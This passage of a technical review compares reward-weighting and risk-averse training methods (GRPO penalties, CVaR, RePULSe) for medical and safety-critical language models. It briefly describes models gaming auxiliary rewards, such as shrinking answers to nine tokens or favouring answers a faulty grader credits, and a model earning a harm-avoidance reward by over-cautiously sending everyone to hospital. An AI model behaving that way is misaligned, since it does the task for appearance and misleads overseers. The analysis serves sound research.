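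Sampling a critical case ten times as often gives the same 17% on average, but with new outputs each time. For the policy that is right 5% of the time, one group of eight outputs has a 34% chance of containing a right one, and ten groups have a 98% chance. Extra sampling can therefore find a rare right answer, whereas a weight on the advantage can only amplify one that has already been sampled.

Those cases require ten times as much generation, and a model that sees the same few emergencies repeatedly may memorise them. *MedGuardBench* partly avoids this by adding new cases. It kept the training scenarios on which eight sampled answers disagreed or were all wrong, then added about 1,000 hard cases, including some that differ from an existing case in a single fact. However, it selected cases for difficulty rather than severity.

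### A safety penalty for a therapy chatbot

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, tested several penalty sizes on a four-billion-parameter therapy chatbot that practised on simulated patients. A larger language model judged each complete session. It scored nine therapeutic skills from 0 to 6, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1, and checked for four violations: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or impaired daily functioning. The reward was

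$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{9} s_i - \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{4} v_j$$

where $s_i$ is a skill score, $v_j$ is 1 if violation $j$ occurred and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per violation.

| Model | Average skill | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Trained, $\lambda$ = 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Trained, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Trained, $\lambda$ = 0.2 or 1.0 | unstable training | unstable training |

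Training without the penalty made the chatbot much more skilful but no safer. It failed to address a crisis in 70% of sessions, compared with 60% before training and 10% after training with the penalty. Huang and colleagues kept a penalty of 0.1. Two licensed practitioners rated only 20 sessions per model, without knowing which model had produced them. They also found fewer violations after training with that penalty, though the drop was smaller, from 0.38 to 0.20.

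The size of the penalty still matters after GRPO's normalisation here because skill scores vary from session to session, so a group rarely has just two reward levels. The penalty is surprisingly small. Under the published formula, one violation lowers the reward as much as losing 0.6 of a point on one of the nine skill scales.

The reason doubling the penalty caused trouble is less clear. Huang and colleagues say that larger penalties often made the total reward negative early in training, which destabilised the updates. But GRPO subtracts the group mean, so a negative reward is not a problem in itself. The untrained model's skill scores also add up to about 1.4, and it commits about 1.5 violations per session, so a penalty of 0.2 per violation would subtract only 0.3 and leave an average total of about 1.1. The explanation would fit better if the code averaged the nine skills instead of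 adding them, since the average starts at only 0.16. The penalty would then be nine times heavier relative to skill than the formula implies, so it is worth checking whether the code adds or averages before copying the value of 0.1.

A heavier penalty also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. When Huang and colleagues compared the judge with human experts, 31 of its 52 flags for self-harm or harm to others were false alarms, and it missed 5 of 26 real violations. They accept this balance because a missed crisis is worse than an unnecessary flag. That makes sense for screening, but in training the model is also penalised for every false flag.

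### A weighted reward for medication risks

*MedGuardBench* uses a more complex set of weights. Its models read a patient's profile and a proposed prescription, name which of 17 listed risks apply, and judge whether the prescription is safe. The reward penalises missing an unsafe prescription most heavily. It also penalises false flags, contradictions and excessive length, and a wrong verdict cuts the credit for naming risks to a quarter.

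The researchers compared this training with two supervised alternatives. The first was fine-tuning on explanations written by a larger model. The second, Context Unrolling, trained the fine-tuned model further to write its own check of the patient's details before reaching a verdict. GRPO also started from the fine-tuned model. The table gives results for five of the twelve starting models, tested on 379 unsafe and 350 safe prescriptions for drugs absent from training. Each cell shows the share of unsafe prescriptions caught, then the share of safe ones wrongly flagged.

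| Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Context Unrolling | GRPO with weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98.4% / 24.6% | 97.1% / 17.1% | 95.5% / 12.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.6% / 13.4% | 96.0% / 7.2% | 97.6% / 12.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 97.9% / 26.0% | 97.4% / 17.4% | 98.2% / 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 96.3% / 16.9% | 96.6% / 10.9% | 98.4% / 28.3% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 95.3% / 15.4% | 96.6% / 16.9% | 98.4% / 40.1% |

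Compared with supervised fine-tuning, the weighted reward increased the share of unsafe prescriptions caught for ten of the twelve models, but it also increased false alarms for seven. With it, ShieldGemma-2B caught about 12 more unsafe prescriptions and raised about 86 more false alarms, or about seven per extra catch. That is worthwhile if a missed hazard is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, at least as long as clinicians don't start ignoring the warnings. Context Unrolling usually gave fewer false alarms while catching over 95% of the unsafe prescriptions.

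The clearest benefit was in hazards that take several steps to recognise. For allergies and adverse reactions, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false flags, rose from 43.7 to 68.7 for Qwen3-8B and improved for every model tested. But the penalty for false flags seems to have suppressed some rare categories, such as risks related to body weight, so error weighting that improves detection of one kind of rare case can worsen detection of another.

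This comparison is between whole training recipes, so it can't show how much the severity weights contributed. But it does show that the same weights can have very different effects on different models. The researchers used one set of weights for every model, and false alarms roughly halved for Qwen3-4B but more than doubled for ShieldGemma-2B.

### Weights for rare actions and difficult prompts

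Some methods set the weights automatically, using how often something happens rather than a human judgement of severity. Inverse Frequency Policy Optimization weights types of action this way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* for models that can look up a document of safety rules before answering. During reinforcement learning, the models tended to consult the rules too often, and direct answers became rare.

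The method multiplies each normalised advantage by

$$w_i = \text{clip}\left(\frac{(G/N_i)^{\tau}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(G/N_j)^{\tau}},\; w_{\min},\; w_{\max}\right)$$

where $N_i$ is the number of outputs in the group that took the same type of action as output $i$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly rarity counts. If seven of eight outputs consult the rules and $\tau$ is 1, each of those seven gets a weight of 0.57 and the direct answer gets 4, before clipping. Both types of action then have a combined weight of 4.

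| Model | Safe answers, before and after | Needless refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0% → 98.9% | 16.3% → 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.2% → 99.0% | 15.0% → 4.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.6% → 98.6% | 17.0% → 5.8% |

The "before" results were measured after supervised training, and the "after" results were measured after adding reinforcement learning with the new weights, so the gains reflect the reward as well as the weights. They are still impressive, especially the drop in needless refusals. But the extra weight went to answering without consulting the safety rules, which is usually the less cautious action, so the results don't show that the method protects critical cases.

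Asymmetric prompt weighting gives extra weight to prompts that the model usually gets wrong. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) tested several versions in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The simplest, Linear-R, divides by the success rate $p$ instead of the standard deviation, so the advantage is $(r_i - p)/p$.

| Right outputs out of 8 | GRPO, right / wrong | Linear-R, right / wrong |
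|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / −1 |
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 7.00 / −1 |
| 4 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 1.00 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.14 / −1 |

Linear-R still gives a training signal when every output fails, because each wrong output gets an advantage of −1. This makes those outputs less likely but doesn't identify a better one. The signal is probably more useful in triage, with a handful of possible actions, than in open-ended writing, where the probability can move to countless other bad answers.

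In one experiment, a three-billion-parameter model that started with 2.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles reached about 80% with Linear-R and 74% with GRPO. Heckel and colleagues found a similar advantage in another run that started with very low accuracy. But when supervised training had already raised accuracy to 30% or 40%, the weighting made no notable difference. All the tasks were mathematical. Medical models often go through supervised training first, so the benefit may not carry over to them.

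Difficulty is also a poor substitute for severity. If a model handles an emergency correctly seven times out of eight, the remaining error is still unacceptable, yet Linear-R penalises it less than half as heavily as GRPO does. A prompt with a wrong reference answer gets a large weight because it looks impossibly difficult.

### Can any fixed weight be safe?

Li and colleagues argue that when training adds several rewards together, no fixed set of weights is safe across prompts of varying difficulty. They consider a primary reward, such as correctness, added to an auxiliary reward that is easier to earn, such as brevity.

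Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1. On a hard prompt, all eight answers are wrong but one is brief, so it earns 0.1 and the rest earn 0. As with partial credit, GRPO gives the brief answer the full advantage of 2.65, and cutting the weight on brevity to 0.001 wouldn't change this. The model learns to be brief, which presumably leaves it less room to reason and so produces more groups in which every answer is wrong.

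Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics with two auxiliary rewards. One favoured answers under 200 tokens. The other imitated a faulty grader that gives credit for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table shows the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B model | Brevity, 4B model | Negative answers, 1.7B model | Negative answers, 4B model |
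|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Auxiliary credit only when correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

The 0.9/0.1 weighting failed in three of the four settings. With the brevity reward, the larger model's answers shrank to about nine tokens. A version that adjusts its weights during training using Lagrange multipliers, a tool from constrained optimisation, failed in all four settings.

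The evidence for the general claim is weaker than these failures suggest. The main theorem covers only rules that treat the two rewards equally. The case against unequal weights relies on the cancellation argument and on experiments. The sweep on the smaller model included no auxiliary-reward weights below 0.1. That weight also worked for the larger model with negative answers, so some weights are safe in some settings.

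The cancellation depends on dividing by the group's standard deviation, too. Without that division, Li and colleagues' own model implies a simple condition. Let $\rho$ be the chance that an output aimed at the primary goal achieves it, leaving aside outputs that satisfy both goals. Aiming for the primary goal then earns more on average whenever

$$\rho\, w_{\text{primary}} > w_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

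This holds if $\rho$ is above 11% with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, or above about 1% with weights of 0.99 and 0.01. A designer who knows how difficult the cases are can therefore choose a safe weight, but no positive auxiliary weight is safe for a case that the model has no chance of getting right. The main experiments combine Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so they don't test whether adjusting the weights works.

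A severity weight makes the same error count for more, whereas an auxiliary reward is given for something else. The argument applies when the reward also contains something easy to earn, as clinical rewards often do. For example, Murphy and Saenz charge for each question, so a model can always save money by asking fewer questions. The same mechanism could also make a model too cautious. If part of the reward is for avoiding harm, a model can earn that part by sending everyone to hospital.

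Li and colleagues' remedy is to give auxiliary credit only to outputs that achieve the primary goal. With their settings, a wrong answer earns 0 however brief it is, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a brief correct one earns 1. This shortened answers by 33% to 44% and kept accuracy within about five points of that achieved by training on correctness alone. The equivalent in triage would be to reward a dialogue for being short only if it ends in a safe decision.

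This requires the designer to put one goal above the rest, which is easier when the goal is to avoid missing heart attacks than when two serious harms compete. It also gives no signal when every output fails, because all of them earn 0. If the model always sends a particular patient home, it no longer earns a reward for doing so quickly, but it still needs an outside example of the right decision, such as the reference answers that *MedGuardBench* inserts.

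## Can training improve the worst outcomes instead of the average?

Training can improve the worst-scoring outputs, at least for small models on sentiment, toxicity and harmlessness tasks. The same methods are much less certain to protect critical cases. A low score is not the same as severe harm, and "the worst outcomes" can mean either the worst outputs for each prompt or the results on the worst prompts.

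### How CVaR changes the preferred policy

CVaR is the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose policy A scores 1 nine times in ten and −4 one time in ten, while policy B always scores 0.4. A has the higher average, 0.5. At $\alpha$ = 0.2, only the worst fifth of outcomes counts. For A, half of that fifth scores −4 and half scores 1, so its CVaR is −1.5. B's CVaR is 0.4, so B is better by this measure.

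| $\alpha$ | CVaR of policy A | CVaR of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the plain average) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | −1.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 or less | −4.00 | 0.40 |

A stays ahead only while $\alpha$ is above 0.83.

Chaudhary and colleagues define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or below the $\alpha$-quantile, as do Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. That definition works for continuous scores but fails when many outcomes tie, as they routinely do with right-or-wrong rewards. For policy A at $\alpha$ = 0.2, the quantile is 1 and every outcome is at or below it, so the definition gives the plain average of 0.5.

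A second formula, which Liu and colleagues use for training, handles ties correctly:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big]\right\}$$

Here $Z$ is the reward, $\eta$ is an adjustable threshold, and $(\eta - Z)_+$ is the shortfall below the threshold, or zero if there is none. For policy A at $\alpha$ = 0.2, a threshold of 0 gives 0 − 5 × 0.4 = −2. A threshold of 1 gives 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5, and a threshold of 2 gives −5.5. The maximum, at a threshold of 1, is the correct CVaR of −1.5.

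### The gradient acts only on the tail

Differentiating this formula with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ gives a policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{r \le \eta\}\,(r - \eta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}\{r \le \eta\}$ is 1 for outputs at or below the threshold and 0 for the rest. Its product with $(r-\eta)/\alpha$ acts as the advantage, which is zero above the threshold and never positive. Training therefore makes outputs below the threshold less likely but does not directly make those above it more likely. For policy A, the advantage is 0 for each success and −5/0.2 = −25 for each failure. Ordinary training with the average reward as its baseline would give 0.5 and −4.5.

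The threshold $\eta$ needs a separate update. The derivative of the objective with respect to $\eta$ is $1 - P(r \le \eta)/\alpha$, so the update raises the threshold when less than a fraction $\alpha$ of outputs scores below it and lowers it when more than that fraction does.

This gradient can vanish when a policy most needs correcting. For the chest-pain message, the reward is 1 for sending the patient to the emergency department and 0 for anything else.

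| Chance of the right output | Average reward | CVaR at $\alpha$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With right-or-wrong rewards on a single prompt, CVaR over the worst fifth of outputs gives no signal until the policy is right 80% of the time, because until then that entire fifth is wrong. Above 80%, its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by five. Graded rewards reduce the problem because they distinguish bad outputs from worse ones.

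Reinforcement learning researchers used CVaR long before it was applied to language models. Chaudhary and colleagues trace its use through policy-gradient work from 2015 and *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, which Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov published in 2019. That paper uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which a network predicts the whole spread of future rewards rather than only their average.

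### Worst outputs or worst prompts?

A language model's reward varies for two reasons. Some prompts are harder than others, and the policy can answer the same prompt well or badly. A designer can therefore take the tail in three ways:

- over the outputs to each prompt, then average across prompts, which targets a policy's unlucky answers;
- over all outputs to all prompts in one pool, which mixes unlucky answers with hard prompts;
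- over prompts, ranked by their average reward, which targets the cases the policy handles worst.

The choice matters a great deal for critical cases. In the 1,000-case example, the trained model was right on 85% of the 980 ordinary cases and 40% of the 20 critical ones. Suppose those percentages are also the model's chance of being right on each case of that type. At $\alpha$ = 0.2, the three objectives come out as follows.

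| Tail taken over | Value | Weight that critical cases carry |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs to each prompt | 0.245 | None |
| All outputs pooled | 0.205 | 2%, the same as in the plain average |
| Prompts | 0.805 | 10% |

The per-prompt tail gives no weight to the critical cases, because the worst fifth of outputs on each of them is all wrong. The pooled tail contains all 159 errors and 41 successes, so its value is 1 minus five times the error rate, which is average accuracy on a different scale. Only the tail over prompts gives critical cases extra weight, and only because the model happens to do worst on them. At $\alpha$ = 0.02, it would consist of exactly the 20 critical cases.

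Neither of the two CVaR methods below takes the tail over prompts. Risk-Averse RLHF pools all outputs, while Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning works within each prompt.

### Risk-Averse RLHF

Chaudhary and colleagues adapted CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which normally maximises the average score from a reward model. Their method, Risk-Averse RLHF, changes which outputs enter the update. In each iteration it does the following:

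1. It samples 128 prompts and generates one output for each.
2. It scores the outputs with a reward model.
3. It keeps the outputs with the lowest scores and discards the rest.
4. It runs PPO on the outputs it kept, with a KL penalty.

Liu and colleagues describe this objective as the worst outcomes for each prompt, averaged over prompts. The published algorithm can't compute that because it uses only one output per prompt, which doesn't show how outputs to that prompt vary.

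The method does not start with the tail. For the first 30 iterations it uses the whole batch, so that the policy also learns from good outputs. It then shrinks the number it keeps at a constant rate:

$$B_0 = \big\lceil B \cdot \max\big(\alpha,\; 1 - K(i - i_0)\big) \big\rceil, \qquad K = \frac{1-\alpha}{\lceil \rho M \rceil - i_0}$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $i$ is the current iteration, $i_0$ is 30, $M$ is the total number of iterations, and $\rho$ = 0.95 sets when the shrinking ends. In the sentiment task, $\alpha$ was 0.4 and training lasted 194 iterations. The batch therefore reached its final size of 52 at iteration 185, which left only ten iterations at the nominal risk level. Over the whole run, the method used about 73% of its samples, so it is a fairly mild form of tail training.

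The tasks were also simple. In one, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. In the other two, it had to continue Wikipedia comments or web text without being toxic. The table gives average classifier scores on the worst-scoring prompts, and higher scores are better. The figures after ± are standard deviations across three training runs.

| Task | After supervised fine-tuning | Standard RLHF | Risk-Averse RLHF |
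|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Non-toxic Wikipedia comments | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Non-toxic web text | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The toxicity gains are well above the variation between runs. The sentiment gain is larger but noisier. In all three tasks, "worst" refers to the text of the prompt, such as a review that opens with insults. The scores are averages over those prompts, so they don't show how bad the worst response to an ordinary prompt could be.

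The more surprising claim is that these models "actually perform better than a traditional RLHF-tuned policy over all prompts". On web text, the overall score rose from 4.29 with standard RLHF to 4.58. For GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the overall sentiment score rose from 1.01 to 1.24, and the score on the worst prompts rose from −1.51 to −1.11. Each overall comparison is based on one training run, and a 24-hour compute limit stopped the GPT-J run after 70% of the data.

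Training on the tail can raise the average if the low-scoring prompts have the most room for improvement and the same skill helps everywhere. Both conditions plausibly hold here. A cheerful review opening needs little help, and learning to turn a hostile one around doesn't make the model worse at continuing cheerful ones. The toxicity test sets also favour the method. Half of their prompts are toxic, compared with 30% in training, so a model that improves mainly on toxic prompts shows a larger average gain on the test sets than it would on the training mix. The conditions are less likely to hold in triage, where urgency that helps an emergency patient is wrong for someone with a cold.

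Chaudhary and colleagues' sample continuations for low-scoring prompts also show how little the reward measures. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues with "was fantastic and I loved", which scores +0.69 but makes less sense as a review than the standard model's more mixed continuation, which scores −1.50. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of human-written texts, rose from 44.3 with standard RLHF to 47.4 with the risk-averse model. A smaller $\alpha$ raised both the reward and the perplexity.

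### One model with an adjustable risk level

Risk-Averse RLHF fixes $\alpha$ before training, so a hospital and a creative-writing service would need separate models. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so an operator can make it more or less risk-averse without retraining. Earlier work in robotics did something similar for navigation.

Each training round has five steps:

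1. Sample eight prompts and give each one a risk level from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.
2. Generate 32 outputs for each prompt at its assigned risk level.
3. Compute each output's regularised reward, $G = r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which subtracts the KL charge from the reward.
4. Predict the threshold $\eta$ for that prompt and risk level with a small separate network.
5. Update the threshold network and the policy together.

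The policy update multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by

$$\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}(\eta - G)_+ \;-\; \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\{G \le \eta\}$$

The first $\eta$ is a baseline that cancels on average. The middle term is the tail penalty from the CVaR gradient. The last term appears because $G$ depends on the policy's probabilities. The effect of that dependence averages to zero in ordinary training but not within the tail, so the last term moves the policy slightly further away from low-scoring outputs.

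The model responds to $\alpha$ through five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. A gating network mixes the five sets according to $\alpha$, and the original parameters stay frozen. The additions increase Pythia-70M's 70 million parameters by about 1%. Using one set instead of five clearly worsened the results, while using 16 or 32 brought almost no gain over five.

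The most safety-relevant test used prompts that can elicit harmful answers in 19 categories. A cost model scored 64 outputs per prompt. The table shows the average score of the worst 20% to 80% of outputs, with higher scores meaning less harm. The adjustable model was not trained on the risk levels tested.

| Pythia-70M | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
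| Untrained, with the risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, $\alpha$ fixed at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, a separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the performance of separate models for each level, as Liu and colleagues set out to show. But on this task, being able to adjust the level adds little. A single model trained at $\alpha$ = 0.1 stays within 0.06 of the adjustable one at every level, while standard deviations across training runs are around 0.2. An operator could choose the most risk-averse model and lose almost nothing by this measure. However, the test did not measure helpfulness, and the usual reason to choose a larger $\alpha$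 is that caution makes a model less helpful.

Liu and colleagues also tried blending two separately trained models by averaging their logits, the raw scores behind each token's probability. The blend reached only 7.20 on the worst 20%. A blend can't easily produce a behaviour that both models avoid. Suppose one model refuses 98% of the time, the other complies recklessly 98% of the time, and each gives a balanced answer 1% of the time. An equal blend would give the balanced answer less than 5% of the time.

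#### Is selecting the lowest scorers a weaker method?

Liu and colleagues think training can improve the worst outcomes instead of the average. They point out that keeping the lowest scorers in a batch makes the optimisation error hard to analyse. They trained their method at each fixed risk level and report that it beat Risk-Averse RLHF in most cases. They conclude that this kind of hard selection can be less effective than following the CVaR gradient with a learned threshold.

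The comparison doesn't isolate that difference. Their method and their evaluation both take the tail within each prompt, whereas Risk-Averse RLHF optimises a tail pooled across prompts. Some of the advantage could come from training on the quantity that the test measures. A fairer test would give both methods the same samples and the same definition of the tail.

The guarantee for unseen risk levels is also too loose to be useful. It bounds the loss by $\varepsilon + 2Lh$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error at the trained levels, $h$ is the gap between them, and $L$ is at least the range of possible scores divided by the smallest $\alpha$. With a gap of 0.2 and a smallest $\alpha$ of 0.1, the second term alone is at least four times the range of possible scores, so the support for interpolation comes from the experiments.

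#### Problems in the reported numbers

Some of the baseline figures can't all be right. In the film-review task, the score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. For the Risk-Averse RLHF model trained at $\alpha$ = 0.9, the reported averages are 0.49 for the worst 40% of outputs and 0.69 for the worst 60%. The outputs between those two cut-offs would then have to average

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.69 - 0.4 \times 0.49}{0.2} = 1.09$$

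The toxicity figures for the same baseline have a similar problem, because they imply a positive average for a group of outputs whose scores can't be above zero. These errors don't directly affect the adjustable model's scores, but they make its comparisons with fixed models on those two tasks unreliable.

Liu and colleagues repeated the harmlessness test with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and report performance comparable to that of separate models, but these results are also puzzling. Before training, Llama scores −2.70 on the worst 20%, compared with −2.83 for Pythia-70M. Such similar scores are surprising because Llama is more than a hundred times larger and was already trained to follow instructions, while Pythia was not. The prompted version and the fixed models trained at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 also score between 0.11 and 0.12 higher on Llama than on Pythia. This nearly constant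 gap needs an explanation before the Llama results are treated as independent evidence that the method scales.

### Why the tail is hard to learn from

A small $\alpha$ leaves few outputs in the tail, only about six in a batch of 128 at $\alpha$ = 0.05. An average over six samples is roughly four and a half times as noisy as one over 128. The error bound that Liu and colleagues derive for the threshold update grows with $1/\alpha^2$, so moving from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound a hundred times larger. They never trained below 0.1, although they note that energy applications often use values between 0.01 and 0.1.

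A batch may contain no critical cases. If 2% of prompts are critical, a random batch of 128 contains two or three on average, and about one batch in 13 contains none.

A method that trains only on failures may also never teach the model to produce good outputs. The chest-pain example shows one version of this problem, in which the policy improves but the worst fifth of its outputs stays equally bad. Chaudhary and colleagues take their gradual schedule from Greenberg and colleagues, who proposed it in 2022 because risk-averse training can get stuck in poor solutions. Chaudhary and colleagues also start from a model that supervised fine-tuning has already made more positive, so that some good outputs appear from the beginning. Both measures depend on having good outputs early in training, so they would do little for a model like the one Murphy and Saenz trained without any high-risk examples,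 which never chose emergency treatment.

Bad outputs become rare late in training, so the model gets almost no direct training against them. If a dangerous answer has a probability of 0.1%, a group of eight outputs contains it less than 1% of the time. But a service that handles a million such requests would still give that answer about a thousand times.

### Searching for bad outputs

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this late-stage problem by training a second model to find the policy's bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, aims this second model at a distribution that favours outputs with low rewards but still takes account of how likely the policy is to produce them:

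$$\sigma(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-\kappa\, r(x,y)}$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how strongly low rewards count. Suppose a policy gives a safe answer worth 1 with probability 99.9% and a dangerous answer worth −4 with probability 0.1%. The dangerous answer makes up 13% of the target distribution at $\kappa = 1$ and 96% at $\kappa = 2$.

Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy generates outputs, and an ordinary reinforcement learning update raises their expected reward.
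2. The second model generates outputs that it expects to score badly.
3. The algorithm reweights these outputs to match the target distribution more closely, giving less weight to any that the second model produces too often.
4. A further update lowers the policy's probability of producing them.
5. The second model trains to follow the target, which keeps moving as the policy improves.

The combined policy update is

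$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \;-\; c\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline and $c$ sets the strength of the push against bad outputs. With $c$ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the first term still uses the policy's normal outputs, the method avoids the problem of seeing only failures. The training loss for the second model also rewards it for covering many kinds of bad output, rather than finding one and repeating it.

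Zhao and colleagues first tested this on a problem small enough to check exactly. A small language model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and they computed the total probability that the completion contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that probability quickly at first, then barely lowered it further. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a much lower probability, with almost the same average reward.

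They then trained two chat models, with 135 million and one billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They counted an output as bad if its reward fell below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger. For the larger model, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of bad outputs than the alternatives. It also did so for the smaller model when that rate was already low. Using CVaR as the measure led to similar conclusions.

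RePULSe also beat one of the alternatives that used the same extra penalty but drew its samples from the policy itself, which suggests that the search contributes something beyond the penalty. It appeared to reduce the success of an automated attack that appends misleading text to a prompt, though the test used only ten prompts.

RePULSe achieved these results with half as many policy updates as the other methods. Zhao and colleagues limited its updates because generating two sets of outputs takes about twice as much computation. Half as many was enough because, with a strong KL penalty, all the methods had nearly finished improving. With weaker penalties, RePULSe fell far behind ordinary methods that had twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect it to overtake them with enough training, but they did not show this outside the two-token experiment.

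Scale could also cause difficulties. A model that starts out very safe gives the second model few bad outputs to learn from. A capable second model would itself be harmful, and Zhao and colleagues warn of the damage it could do if someone stole or leaked it.

For critical cases, RePULSe is most useful when the policy is usually right but occasionally dangerous, a situation in which inverse-frequency weighting does little. It loses this benefit if every output to a prompt gets the same low reward, because the target distribution is then identical to the policy and the extra push averages to zero, just as GRPO's advantages do. RePULSe also searches for bad outputs only for the prompts it has, so it can't compensate for a training set that lacks emergencies.

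### Applying risk measures token by token

The methods described so far assign a risk to the finished output. Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment instead applies risk measures token by token. This could in principle focus the correction on the point where an answer goes wrong, such as the word "home" in advice to a patient with chest pain.

Measuring risk at every step can be much stricter than measuring it once. Suppose an output involves two independent decisions, each with a 10% chance of an error that reduces the reward by 1. The total reward is 0 in 81% of cases, −1 in 18% and −2 in 1%. At $\alpha$ = 0.1, the CVaR of the finished output is −1.1. Applying CVaR to the second decision, passing the result back and applying CVaR again to the first gives −2, because the worst tenth of outcomes for each decision are all errors. Two steps at 10% therefore evaluate the output by its worst 1% of cases.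 Over a hundred tokens, the same $\alpha$ would evaluate it by a case that almost never happens, so a designer who nests risk measures in this way needs a much larger $\alpha$ at each token.

### Low reward and severe harm

CVaR identifies the worst outputs by reward alone. The table shows how this affects the 1,000-case example. "Unweighted" means that every error has a reward of −1, and "weighted" means that a critical miss has a reward of −50. The last column shows an alternative model that makes no ordinary errors but misses nine critical cases. All CVaR figures are calculated from the pooled outputs.

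| | Before training | After training | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 196 | 147 | 0 |
| Critical misses | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Unweighted CVaR, $\alpha$ = 0.2 | −1.00 | −0.80 | −0.05 |
| Weighted average | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.45 |
| Weighted CVaR, $\alpha$ = 0.02 | −15.7 | −30.4 | −22.5 |

Without severity weights, CVaR improves after training even though the number of missed critical cases doubles. With severity weights, the average is enough to show that the trained model is worse. CVaR changes the result for the alternative model, which has the best weighted average of the three because it eliminated 196 small errors. Its CVaR is still worse than before training because it misses three more critical cases, and no number of ordinary successes can offset those when only the worst 2% of outcomes count. Someone who thinks such misses should never be traded for fewer small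 errors has a reason to prefer CVaR, but only once the reward accounts for severity.

A practical advantage of pooled selection in Risk-Averse RLHF is that it compares raw rewards across prompts, so a severity weight would help determine which outputs enter the update. GRPO's normalisation within each group cancels such weights, but normalising after selection would not change which outputs were selected.

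A learned reward model gives its lowest scores to harmful outputs, but also to outputs that are bad in harmless ways or that it has scored incorrectly. When Zhao and colleagues read their samples, they found that nonsense and irrelevant text typically scored low too. They set strict cut-offs to exclude most of it and accepted that they would miss some undesirable outputs. Training on a fixed worst fraction doesn't allow this, because the fraction determines the cut-off. If only 1% of outputs are dangerous and $\alpha$ is 0.1, at least nine-tenths of the tail is something else.

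## Can a limit on harm be enforced case by case?

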